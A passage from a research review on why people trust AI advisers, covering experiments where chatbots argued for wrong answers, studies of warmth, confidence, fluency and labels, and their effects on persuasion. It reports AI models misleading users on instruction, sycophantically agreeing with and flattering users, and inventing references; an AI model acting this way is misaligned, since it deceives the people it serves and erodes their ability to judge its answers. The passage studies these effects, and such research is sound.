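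Experiment 3 also tested whether the AI needed a conversation to persuade people. About half of the 420 students received only a one-line hint from "The LLM Assistant" naming the answer it claimed was correct. On the final question, where the AI was always wrong, hints persuaded 17 per cent of people and conversations persuaded 42 per cent. Hints were also more persuasive when the AI had a record of being right. Among people who got feedback, the final hint persuaded 25 per cent of those whose earlier hints had been helpful and 6 per cent of those whose earlier hints had been unhelpful. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may simply have learned whether the adviser's answer was a useful signal, rather than building a relationship with it over the five conversations.

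### Why people didn't learn without feedback

Some earlier studies found that people can learn which advisers to trust without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, briefly showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots and asked which contained more. The volunteers then heard a recorded opinion from one of four advisers, two of whom were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. As feedback, half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, and feedback made no reliable difference.

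Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people use agreement as a substitute for feedback. A judge who is sure of her answer can treat an adviser who disagrees as probably wrong, while a judge who is guessing learns little from disagreement. If the judge is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated, then:

probability that they agree = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

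The task was designed so that volunteers would be right about 71 per cent of the time before hearing advice. They would therefore agree with the better advisers on about 63 per cent of trials and with the worse ones on about 54 per cent. The difference is small, but each volunteer heard each adviser a hundred times and so had many chances to notice it.

Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. Each adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, and the participant had been confident in her answer all four times. A participant who judged the adviser only by her own first answers would have scored the helpful and unhelpful versions the same, two out of four.

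People also changed their minds during the conversations, which made the unhelpful AI look better than it was. In Experiment 2, the unhelpful AI won 53 per cent of the early disagreements, compared with 83 per cent for the helpful AI. If people counted the adviser as right whenever they ended up agreeing with it, the unhelpful AI would have seemed right about three times out of four, and the helpful one about 3.7 times out of four. People don't count an error against an adviser that has persuaded them of it, so the unhelpful AI's record probably looked quite good to them. The equal reliance in Experiment 2 therefore doesn't show that people ignored a record they knew was terrible.

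People may find it easier to judge an adviser's reliability on everyday questions. Jones and colleagues chose questions that mislead people, and 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. On topics where confidence is a better guide, an adviser that contradicts what someone is sure of is more likely to be wrong. Numerical answers can also expose an adviser's ignorance. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants guessed the years of historical events, and an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 plainly knows little about it. A choice between two options has no such absurd answers, and a chatbot can make an unlikely answer sound reasonable by explaining it.

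When people use agreement as a substitute for feedback, they overrate advisers who make the same mistakes they do. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose which adviser to hear from. People overwhelmingly chose accurate advisers when they had feedback, but without it, in a task about dates, their only clear preference was for advisers who tended to agree with them.

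The need for feedback isn't specific to AI, and paying people to be accurate doesn't remove it. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), people estimated strangers' weights from photographs, with a better chance of winning $100 for more accurate estimates. Some received advice from a fictional adviser who was wrong five times running. When people saw the true weight each time, a confident adviser who had been wrong lost credibility. In a second study, where information about accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser sounded confident.

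### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the start and became more sceptical only when feedback exposed its errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the AI more as it proved reliable.

Experiment 4 tested this more carefully and compared AI with human advisers. Paid American adults, recruited online, discussed the questions either with OpenAI's GPT-5 or with another participant, who had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback, and the advisers were either helpful or mixed. Across all conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with them, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83 and 50 per cent.

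A perfect record added little to the AI's already high success rate, which rose from 83 per cent in the first conversation to 90 per cent in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison may hide some growth in trust, because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. When Jones and colleagues used first conversations with the mixed adviser as the starting point, the rise was from 74 to 90 per cent, but the evidence for it weakened when they used all first conversations and adjusted for whether the AI was arguing for the truth. So trust in a reliable AI may grow somewhat, though here it had little room to.

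According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people show *algorithm aversion* when they discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even though it does better than humans. The opposite is *algorithm appreciation*, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes as following the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Which response people show depends on the context, and experts tend to be more averse to algorithms.

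Experiment 4 resembles both. People followed the AI more than the humans from the start, although the AI's messages were also about four times as long, so the advice differed in more than its label. People also reacted more strongly to the AI's record. On the final question, the helpful AI persuaded 90 per cent of people and the mixed AI 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for helpful humans and 45 per cent for mixed humans. But the AI's errors did not make people turn to humans instead. Even after being wrong twice in four conversations, the AI persuaded at least as many people as a human who had been right every time.

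Surprisingly, a perfect record didn't help the human advisers, even though it helped one-line hints. Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans undermined their record by explaining themselves badly. Human advisers defending a true answer made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People who noticed such mistakes had reason to think that the adviser had been right by luck. It would be sensible to judge a speaker by their arguments in this way, but the experiment did not test whether people were doing so.

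### When the truth had an advantage

An adviser's record matters less if people can recognise a false argument. On the final questions of Experiments 1 and 2, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a false answer. But those were the questions people knew least about, so Jones and colleagues pooled data from all four experiments. They used 677 AI conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and its record did not determine whether it was arguing for the truth. The AI persuaded the participant in 81 per cent of the conversations where its answer was true and 71 per cent of those where it was false.

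The AI's advantage when arguing for the truth grew with people's initial confidence. In the study's statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point at 50 per cent confidence and 17 points at 90 per cent. Most of the increase came from people who had initially been right. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the AI's predicted success in persuading them fell from 82 to 60 per cent, compared with a fall from 83 to 77 per cent for people who had been wrong.

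In the early trials of Experiment 3, without feedback, conversations that contradicted people's answers persuaded 81 per cent when the answer argued for was true and 48 per cent when it was false. For hints, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent. If the gap for conversations arose only because people who are right hold their answers more firmly, false hints should also have persuaded less often than true ones. Something in the conversations seems to have helped people tell true answers from false ones, as the vigilance account predicts when a listener knows enough to test an argument.

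Part of the advantage came from the AI's behaviour. One question was about when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The correct answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54 per cent of conversations. Across the experiments, it conceded in 8 per cent of the conversations where it defended a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where it defended a true one. Without the conversations where it conceded, the overall truth advantage is small enough to be due to chance, although its link with confidence becomes stronger. The AI also used calculations more often when its answer was true. As in the conspiracy experiments, a truth advantage can therefore reflect what the model writes as well as how well people judge it.

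In Experiment 4, where people were about 90 per cent confident in their first answers, the final question allows a comparison between AI and human advisers. Jones and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), but both follow roughly from their pooled success rates:

| Adviser | True answers accepted (%) | False answers accepted (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 78 | 63 | 0.44 | −0.55 |
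| Human | 65 | 33 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

For the AI, z(0.78) is 0.77 and z(0.63) is 0.33, which gives a d′ of 0.77 − 0.33 = 0.44 and a c of −½ × (0.77 + 0.33) = −0.55. These values are as approximate as the earlier ones, and they combine advisers with different records. They also can't be compared directly with the values for the quiz or the fund choice, because people who ignored the persuader in those tasks would still have scored above zero, whereas the adviser here always contradicted people.

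The difference in c shows that people needed less convincing from the AI than from humans. They accepted 13 percentage points more true answers from the AI, but also 30 points more false ones. The lower d′ suggests that they were also worse at telling the AI's true answers from its false ones, but this is uncertain. The truth advantage was clear for humans and only marginal for the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

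If the difference is real, human speakers may explain part of it. When human advisers had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26 per cent if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56 and 43 per cent. People seem to find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false, which gives listeners some protection. GPT-5, by contrast, did not concede in any of 702 conversations.

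### Noticing errors but still following the advice

People's opinions of the adviser were often more accurate than their use of its advice. In Experiment 1, students rated how likely they would be to follow the unhelpful AI in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent of them had just accepted its final answer. Students in Experiment 2 got no feedback and followed the helpful and unhelpful AIs equally often, but they still rated the unhelpful one as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). The students gave these ratings at the end, so some may have started to doubt the adviser only when asked to rate it.

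People also couldn't tell why the AI was wrong. Participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the unhelpful AI in Experiment 1, the average ratings out of 7 were 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions. People apparently considered incompetence and deliberate deception about equally plausible, though the AI was following instructions and could have answered correctly without them.

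If an adviser is guessing, its answer carries no information and the judge should keep her own. If it was told to mislead her, its answer is evidence for the opposite one, and she should also doubt any facts it offers. An adviser that guesses has only a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong four times in a row, so four straight errors are some evidence that it was told to mislead her. That evidence is weaker on questions like these, because an honest adviser could easily share the common misconceptions.

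An AI that people rate highly may still not influence them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won a real-money lottery. Some discussed the decision with an OpenAI chatbot, some with another person and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

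This doesn't mean that people disregarded an adviser they trusted, because neither the chatbot nor the human advisers were told to push for a particular amount, and those that suggested an amount recommended almost the same on average (£36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for humans). The chatbot also agreed with people more often, which may have improved its ratings without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. The study still shows that researchers can't infer how much an adviser will change people's behaviour from how much people say they trust it.

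In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation in their score. People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability got more questions on those subjects right at first, but were no better at resisting the AI when they discussed them. Knowing a subject may help less than being willing to examine the particular argument. The finding about need for cognition is tentative, though, because it came from an analysis of ten traits, and Danry and colleagues found no clear benefit from a related habit of stopping to question one's first answer.

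### Were these people gullible?

Jones and colleagues write that participants "were not merely gullible". They point out that one-line hints and human advisers had much less influence than the AI, and that the AI's influence fell sharply once feedback exposed its errors. These results rule out the simplest form of credulity, but they don't show that people examined the AI's reasons well. A conversation differs from a hint in length, fluency and friendliness as well as in argument, and flattery was among the features associated with successful persuasion.

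Miscalibrated vigilance fits the main pattern better than either of the other accounts. People relied on an adviser that seemed competent, relied on it less when an outside source showed that it was not, and otherwise kept relying on it. Miscalibrated vigilance explains less well why the students who knew about four errors accepted a fifth answer, unless they already had strong reasons to trust chatbots.

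The experiments may also exaggerate how easily AI persuades people. The adviser always disagreed with participants on the final question, so they had more room to move towards its answer than in studies where some people already agree. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had little personal stake in helium balloons. Experiments 1 to 3 used students at one American university. Experiment 4 used a broader sample, but everyone in it received feedback, so nobody has yet shown that older adults also fail to learn without it. Each experiment used a single model, either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and lasted one session.

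Feedback in these experiments was also unusually clear, because the screen showed the correct answer immediately and participants had no reason to doubt it. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a diet or a job application may wait months for a result, and even then can't be sure that the advice caused it. Jones and colleagues did not test whether people learn from feedback that is late, partial or disputed.

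## Whether fluency, confidence and warmth still signal a trustworthy speaker

People who don't know an adviser's record have to rely on how the adviser talks. For example, a surveyor who explains a crack in a wall fluently, says how sure he is and seems to care whether the house stands will usually earn some trust within minutes. These cues are useful between people because a bad adviser finds them hard to produce or faces consequences for misusing them.

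### Why a trust cue works between people

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains the role of cost with costly signalling theory, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi. If B is what a speaker gains by being believed, a signal separates experts from bluffers when:

cost to an expert < B < cost to a bluffer

Suppose the surveyor can explain the crack in ten minutes, while a bluffer who knows nothing about buildings would need a week of reading to explain it as well. If being believed is worth a day's pay, the surveyor gives the explanation and the bluffer doesn't. With a chatbot, either could produce the explanation in seconds, so both give it and the listener can't use it to tell which of them knows about buildings.

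Other cues cost nothing to send. Anyone can say "I'm certain", so only later punishment keeps the claim honest. Bluffing does not pay when:

chance of being caught × loss if caught > B

A surveyor who would earn £500 from a bluff but lose £20,000 of future work if exposed should not bluff if the chance of exposure is above 2.5 per cent. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that such penalties are why Mercier can be right that people are hard to deceive. Human speakers risk their reputations when they speak, and others can consider their interests. A language model sounds like such a speaker but has none of the accountability, so Kubsch concludes that Mercier's confidence does not carry over to AI.

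### Maynard's "Cognitive Trojan Horse"

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, develops a similar idea into a general hypothesis. Maynard assumes that people monitor what they hear for reasons to doubt it, and provisionally accept it if they find none. Evolution and experience with human speakers have taught them what to look for. A chatbot has many features of a good human speaker, such as fluency and helpfulness, which Maynard calls "honest non-signals". These features are real, but they do not come from the knowledge or goodwill that they would indicate in a human.

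People already discount claims that look easy to make and come from someone with something to sell, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town. Maynard argues that they may not discount a chatbot's fluency in the same way, because a careful answer to one person's particular question looks as if it took effort and doesn't appear to come from a seller.

The hypothesis proposes four mechanisms:

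- Fluent text feels true, whatever produced it.
- Warmth combined with apparent competence suggests a well-meaning expert, although the system has nothing at stake.
- People hand over the judging along with the work, for instance by asking a chatbot whether an argument is any good.
- Training on people's preferences teaches models to agree with their users.

Maynard expects these mechanisms to weaken when people have been warned, face high stakes, know the subject, compare several sources or get clear feedback about errors. The hypothesis also implies that people would notice flattery from an AI less often than the same flattery from a person, and that adding hesitation and hedges to AI text would make it less credible. More speculatively, Maynard suggests that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust their own ability to spot errors and are better at finding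 reasons for what they already believe.

Maynard ran no experiments and describes the framework as a source of hypotheses. Some existing results bear on them. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback did reduce reliance on an unreliable adviser. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also harder to persuade in those experiments, which counts against the speculation about sophisticated users. But Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves knowledgeable were easier to mislead. Maynard also cites the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues as showing that AI messages were more persuasive than human-written ones, but those experiments compared AI models with a control group. The comparison with human persuaders came later.

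The hypothesis also leaves open how vigilance fails, because Maynard writes both that it "stands down" and that it works as designed on misleading input. The first would mean that people are credulous towards chatbots, while the second would mean that their vigilance is miscalibrated and that making the cues accurate again should improve their judgment. The evidence on individual cues helps to decide between the two.

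### Fluency, detail and length

A person who explains a difficult subject smoothly has usually thought about it, but a language model writes smoothly because it has learned to continue text in likely ways, and its false sentences are as polished as its true ones. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, users shown no added information about reliability rated fluent false text 6.28 on average and true text 5.78. The difference could be due to chance, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Still, the result is no evidence that people could spot the false text.

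Technical vocabulary has the same problem. Kubsch imagines a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. The correct answer is that some of the energy turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor. If the student is told instead that each bounce "uses up" energy, and knows that energy is conserved, they can reject that answer at once. Another wrong answer uses the work-energy theorem to claim that the ball loses height because gravity removes energy on the way up. Gravity returns that energy on the way down, but this answer sounds more expert than the correct one. A student who feels that it doesn't quite fit may still accept it because of the terminology.

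In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether length has a similar effect by asking 301 Americans how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models. In the second of two experiments, 179 participants saw answers with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short explanation (24 to 34 words) or only the answer and the model's stated confidence (about 9 words).

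People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements. If people had used the extra text to check the reasoning, the long explanations should have helped them. But few participants knew the subjects, so they may have tried to check it and failed.

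### Stated confidence

People who say they are sure are often right, partly because others remember when they were wrong. Kubsch cites research in which listeners preferred a source whose confidence matched its accuracy after they learned that a confident source had made an error.

Confident wording has different causes in a language model than in a person. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that training on human ratings pushes models towards confident answers, probably because raters find them more helpful. It also reports that models tend to favour expressions of certainty and doubt that are common in collections of text. A model's "I'm fairly sure" may therefore partly reflect how common the phrase is. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) found that language models' internal activity differs between texts that people find trustworthy and texts they don't,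 although nobody had trained the models to make this distinction. The difference was most closely linked to impressions of fairness, certainty and accountability. Models have therefore learned what trustworthy writing looks like, but this doesn't show that they use it to seem trustworthy.

Models also have some information about their own reliability that their wording doesn't convey. Steyvers and colleagues found that the probability each model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The 122 people in the first experiment, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, reached only 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, which may explain part of the overestimate, since even someone with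 a fair idea of a model's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' probabilities did much better on the same questions.

In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the probability it assigned to its answer. People's ratings still rose with each step. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched that probability, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Nobody used a chatbot whose wording always matched its probabilities, so this analysis only simulates what one might achieve. People's own answers did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful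 doesn't reveal the right one.

These results suggest that people would judge better if models expressed doubt accurately. They don't show that people were vigilant, because a credulous reader who took the model's word for it would also lower a rating after reading "I am not sure".

### Consistency

A liar has to remember what he said, and a guesser may guess differently the next time, so contradictions expose both. A chatbot can easily stay consistent within a conversation because its earlier replies are part of the text it is continuing. Its consistency is therefore weak evidence that its first reply was right.

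People also test a speaker by pushing back, and someone who gives way quickly was probably unsure. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini questions about common misconceptions, then had a simulated user repeatedly defend an incorrect or alternative answer. With no special instructions, the model ended up with the right answer 59.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 81.9 per cent when the model was told to put accuracy before agreement and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason, and fell to 8.7 per cent when it was told to agree with and validate the user.

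On a separate test of general knowledge without pressure, all versions scored 53 or 54 per cent. The instructions changed how readily the model changed its answers under pressure, but barely affected its accuracy on the knowledge test. A user who can't see the instructions therefore learns little from the model sticking to an answer. Asking again in a new conversation is a better test, because the model has no earlier reply to match. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but matching answers may repeat the same mistake.

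### Apparent lack of self-interest

One reason to trust a person is that they have nothing to gain from a sale, and a chatbot earns no commission either. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) calls one consequence "deferred trust", in which people who think human advisers are biased turn to an AI because it seems neutral.

But a chatbot with no motive to deceive doesn't necessarily have a motive to be accurate. The company that runs it may also want something from its users, as the bank did in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. Knowing about the bank's bonus did not make investors in that experiment harder to persuade. They may have made too little allowance for the bank's motive, or they may have found the arguments convincing anyway. In either case, a chatbot's apparent neutrality is weak evidence of goodwill in whoever wrote its instructions.

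### Whether there is a speaker with intentions

Checking a speaker's honesty means asking what the speaker intends. On a view associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, even understanding a remark involves working out what the speaker means to convey. Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, say this makes conversation with a language model puzzling. In their view, these models produce fluent text without communicative intentions, yet people treat it as meaningful advice.

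Philosophers disagree about that description. Some attribute intentions to any system whose behaviour is best predicted by doing so, and a model that keeps choosing arguments against a bypass behaves as though it had an aim. Others think intentions require beliefs, desires or a stake in the outcome, and doubt that a language model has these.

A listener can exercise some vigilance without knowing whether a language model has interests. Without interests, it may have no benevolence (λ) of its own in the model of motives that Wu and colleagues used, but its replies still depend on the aims of the people who trained and instructed it. If the listener knows who those people are, she can ask what they wanted.

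Kubsch suggests that people usually imagine a speaker who fits the style of the text. A reader who thinks of science as certain and technical may imagine an expert and accept the answer without examining what it says. A reader whose community has suffered harm in the name of science may imagine someone to distrust and reject the same answer, also without examining it.

Yuan and colleagues plan to test whether people evaluate humans and AI differently. They will ask 180 people to judge general-knowledge statements, then show them conflicting answers from a human and an AI. Some participants will learn that the AI is more accurate, some will learn that the human is, and some will get no information about accuracy. If people respond only to reliability, an AI should change as many minds as an equally accurate human.

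### Warmth

Showing concern for someone takes attention, so a person's warmth is some evidence of goodwill. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, since friends tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. A model's warmth takes no effort and may make its answers less accurate.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models on replies that a model had rewritten to be warmer while keeping the same content. They tested the models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when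 the user expressed sadness.

Training three of the models to be cold and direct instead changed their error rates by anywhere from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Training on a new style therefore doesn't reduce accuracy by itself. Between two versions of the same model, a user would have done better to trust the less friendly one. This may not hold between products from different companies, where the warmer model could also be the more capable one.

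*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects people's acceptance of its wrong answers. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave the wrong answer to three. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

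When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often than with the neutral one. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some participants checked every answer, and others checked none. Warmth therefore seems to affect whether people accept an answer more than whether they check it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites other research in which perceived warmth influenced trust in AI more than perceived competence did. If that is typical, people are using how well-meaning an AI seems to judge whether its claims are true.

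### Agreement and flattery

Agreement is good evidence that a person is right when it comes from an independent adviser, but not when the adviser would have agreed with anything. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, even without instructions to be agreeable, gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time on a set of two-answer survey questions. A model that ignored the user's view would have matched it about half the time.

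People often like an AI system that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated a sycophantic model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations. They also trusted its ability and integrity more. The added trust in its integrity was clearly a mistake, because the model had only taken their side, which is not evidence of integrity.

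However, flattery can reduce trust when it becomes too obvious. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave about 1,000 people descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI's reply. The replies were critical, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving or gushing. People noticed the increase in sycophancy from level to level. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became excessive. The fall was clearer for conflicts at work. In quarrels between friends or relatives, people even found the most flattering replies warmer again.

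These people were checking the source, since a credulous listener would not trust a speaker less for flattering too much. But they were reading about a conflict the researchers had supplied, where flattery is probably easier to notice than when an AI takes one's own side. The two results fit together if people recognise gross flattery and miss the milder kind. The milder kind is also more useful for a model that developers train to please its users.

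Naveed and Fain then had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. The "objective" version had instructions to prioritize accuracy while remaining respectful, and the ordinary version had no instructions about style.

| Version | Right answers under pressure (%) | Discussions that changed the person's opinion (%) | Discussions that lowered the person's confidence (%) |
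|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9 | 36.1 | 13.9 |
| Ordinary | 59.6 | 37.7 | 3.6 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7 | 35.7 | 7.0 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7 | 38.9 | 9.7 |

People trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful. The sycophantic versions were not rated significantly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already so agreeable. Although people trusted the objective version less, it did not change fewer opinions.

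The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions but trust in policy discussions, where participants couldn't see how accurate the model was, so the results don't establish that people distrust accuracy. The objective version may have been colder as well as less agreeable. Participants apparently judged it by its manner because they had little other information about it.

### What can still carry information

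The cues that fail are all unrelated to whether a particular answer is true. Some features of a chatbot's replies do help indicate this, including contradictions between two replies or with something the reader already knows.

Citations protect a reader only if she checks them. Kubsch reports that when a leading AI model drafted research proposals without access to the scientific literature, 44.5 per cent of the references were invented. An invented reference looks the same as a real one, so the presence of a reference is weak evidence for a claim. But a reader can find out whether a source exists and supports the claim, and she can't check a confident tone in that way.

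She could also ask a second AI. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used web search did not. The people who chose to ask another AI may have differed in other ways. The experiment also favoured this strategy, because the researchers had planted the chatbot's errors and another system was unlikely to repeat them. Several models may share errors that arise naturally, and when their answers differ, the user still has to decide which model to believe.

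Users might rely on a developer's reputation in place of a speaker's. A company that sells an unreliable assistant can lose customers, so it has some reason to make its models accurate. But its reputation reflects how reliable the answers are on average. Kubsch cites an audit by doctors who judged 5 to 13 per cent of chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. A patient who knew this still would not know which answers to reject. Customers also have to notice errors before they will leave over them. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a company can gain by making its model more agreeable and less accurate. And users can't judge from the developer's reputation what instructions another business has given the same model.

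People may also learn new cues. Maynard notes that people came to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, and Kubsch describes readers who treat uniform confidence as a warning and an admission of doubt as a sign of care. A new cue helps only while it tracks accuracy. If developers find that users trust hedged answers, they can train models to hedge everywhere, which would make hedging as uninformative as confidence is now. Wording that matches the model's own probabilities would be harder to imitate without making the model more accurate, but users would need outside assurance that the two do match.

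### Which failures are credulity

Kubsch judges a listener by how well she uses the evidence she has. By this standard, she makes no mistake in accepting a false claim if nothing she knows contradicts it, but she does make one if she accepts a claim only because it sounded confident, even if it is true.

The clearest case of credulity here comes from research on fluency that Maynard cites. Statements that were easy to read seemed truer, even to people who knew facts that contradicted them, and warnings did not remove the effect. These people could have checked the statements against what they knew, but did not. The participants who never looked up any of a chatbot's answers are harder to classify. They had a reason to rely on it if experience had shown them that chatbots are usually right about trivia, but they were credulous if they had never considered whether it was reliable.

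Trusting a longer explanation, a confident tone or a pleasant manner is mostly miscalibrated vigilance, because in a human speaker each would be at least some evidence of knowledge or goodwill. People also trust gushing replies less, so they don't respond to every pleasing cue in the same way. Accepting a chatbot's wrong trivia answer because it is friendly is a borderline case. Warmth is a weak guide to facts in humans too, so the listener could make the same mistake with a person.

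## Whether labels, warnings and training make people more careful

If people check what a chatbot tells them but rely on poor cues, better information about the chatbot should help them reject more of its false claims while still accepting most of its true ones. If they are credulous, the information should change little. It could also make them distrust everything the chatbot says, so that they believe fewer of its true claims as well as fewer of its false ones.

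An experiment that uses only false claims cannot show whether a warning makes people more discerning or only harder to convince. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of a chatbot's true claims and 60 per cent of its false ones. One warning lowers these figures to 78 and 37 per cent, and another lowers them to 60 and 37. Both reduce acceptance of false claims equally, but the first raises sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, from 0.59 to 1.10, while the second leaves it at 0.59. If 80 of every 100 claims are true, roughly the share in the large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people judge 72 claims correctly with no warning, 75 with the first and 61 with the second.

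### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label and 0.1 points more than with no label, but both differences could be due to chance. About 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. Both labels included the word "expert", so a plain AI label might have had a different effect.

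In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory, or another belief that most experts reject, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to "an expert". Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no detectable difference between the two groups. In the "expert" group, 45 per cent later wrote about their partner as a person and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who had seen through the deception did not change the result.

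Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a difference using a similar method. People with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 12.9 when they thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected an AI to persuade more because it would seem more neutral.

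The researchers weakened this comparison by removing 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The roughly 180 who remained in that group may have been the easiest to fool. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, belief would have fallen by an average of about 9 points across the whole group, much closer to the result for the AI. If the difference is real, it is a case of general distrust, because the model had the same instructions in both groups and people who knew it was an AI resisted corrections that would otherwise have moved them further from a conspiracy theory.

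Labelling workplace emails "Edited by ChatGPT" also reduced their influence in a study by Karabelnicoff and Madsen, who recruited 308 professionals and analysed the answers of 232. Participants estimated how likely one employee was to follow another's advice, before and after reading an email. The label reduced the change in their estimates by about 7 points. A reliable sender increased the change by 21 points and a strong argument by 19, and the label had no detectable effect on either figure. Participants discounted all labelled emails by about the same amount, but still distinguished good senders and arguments from bad ones.

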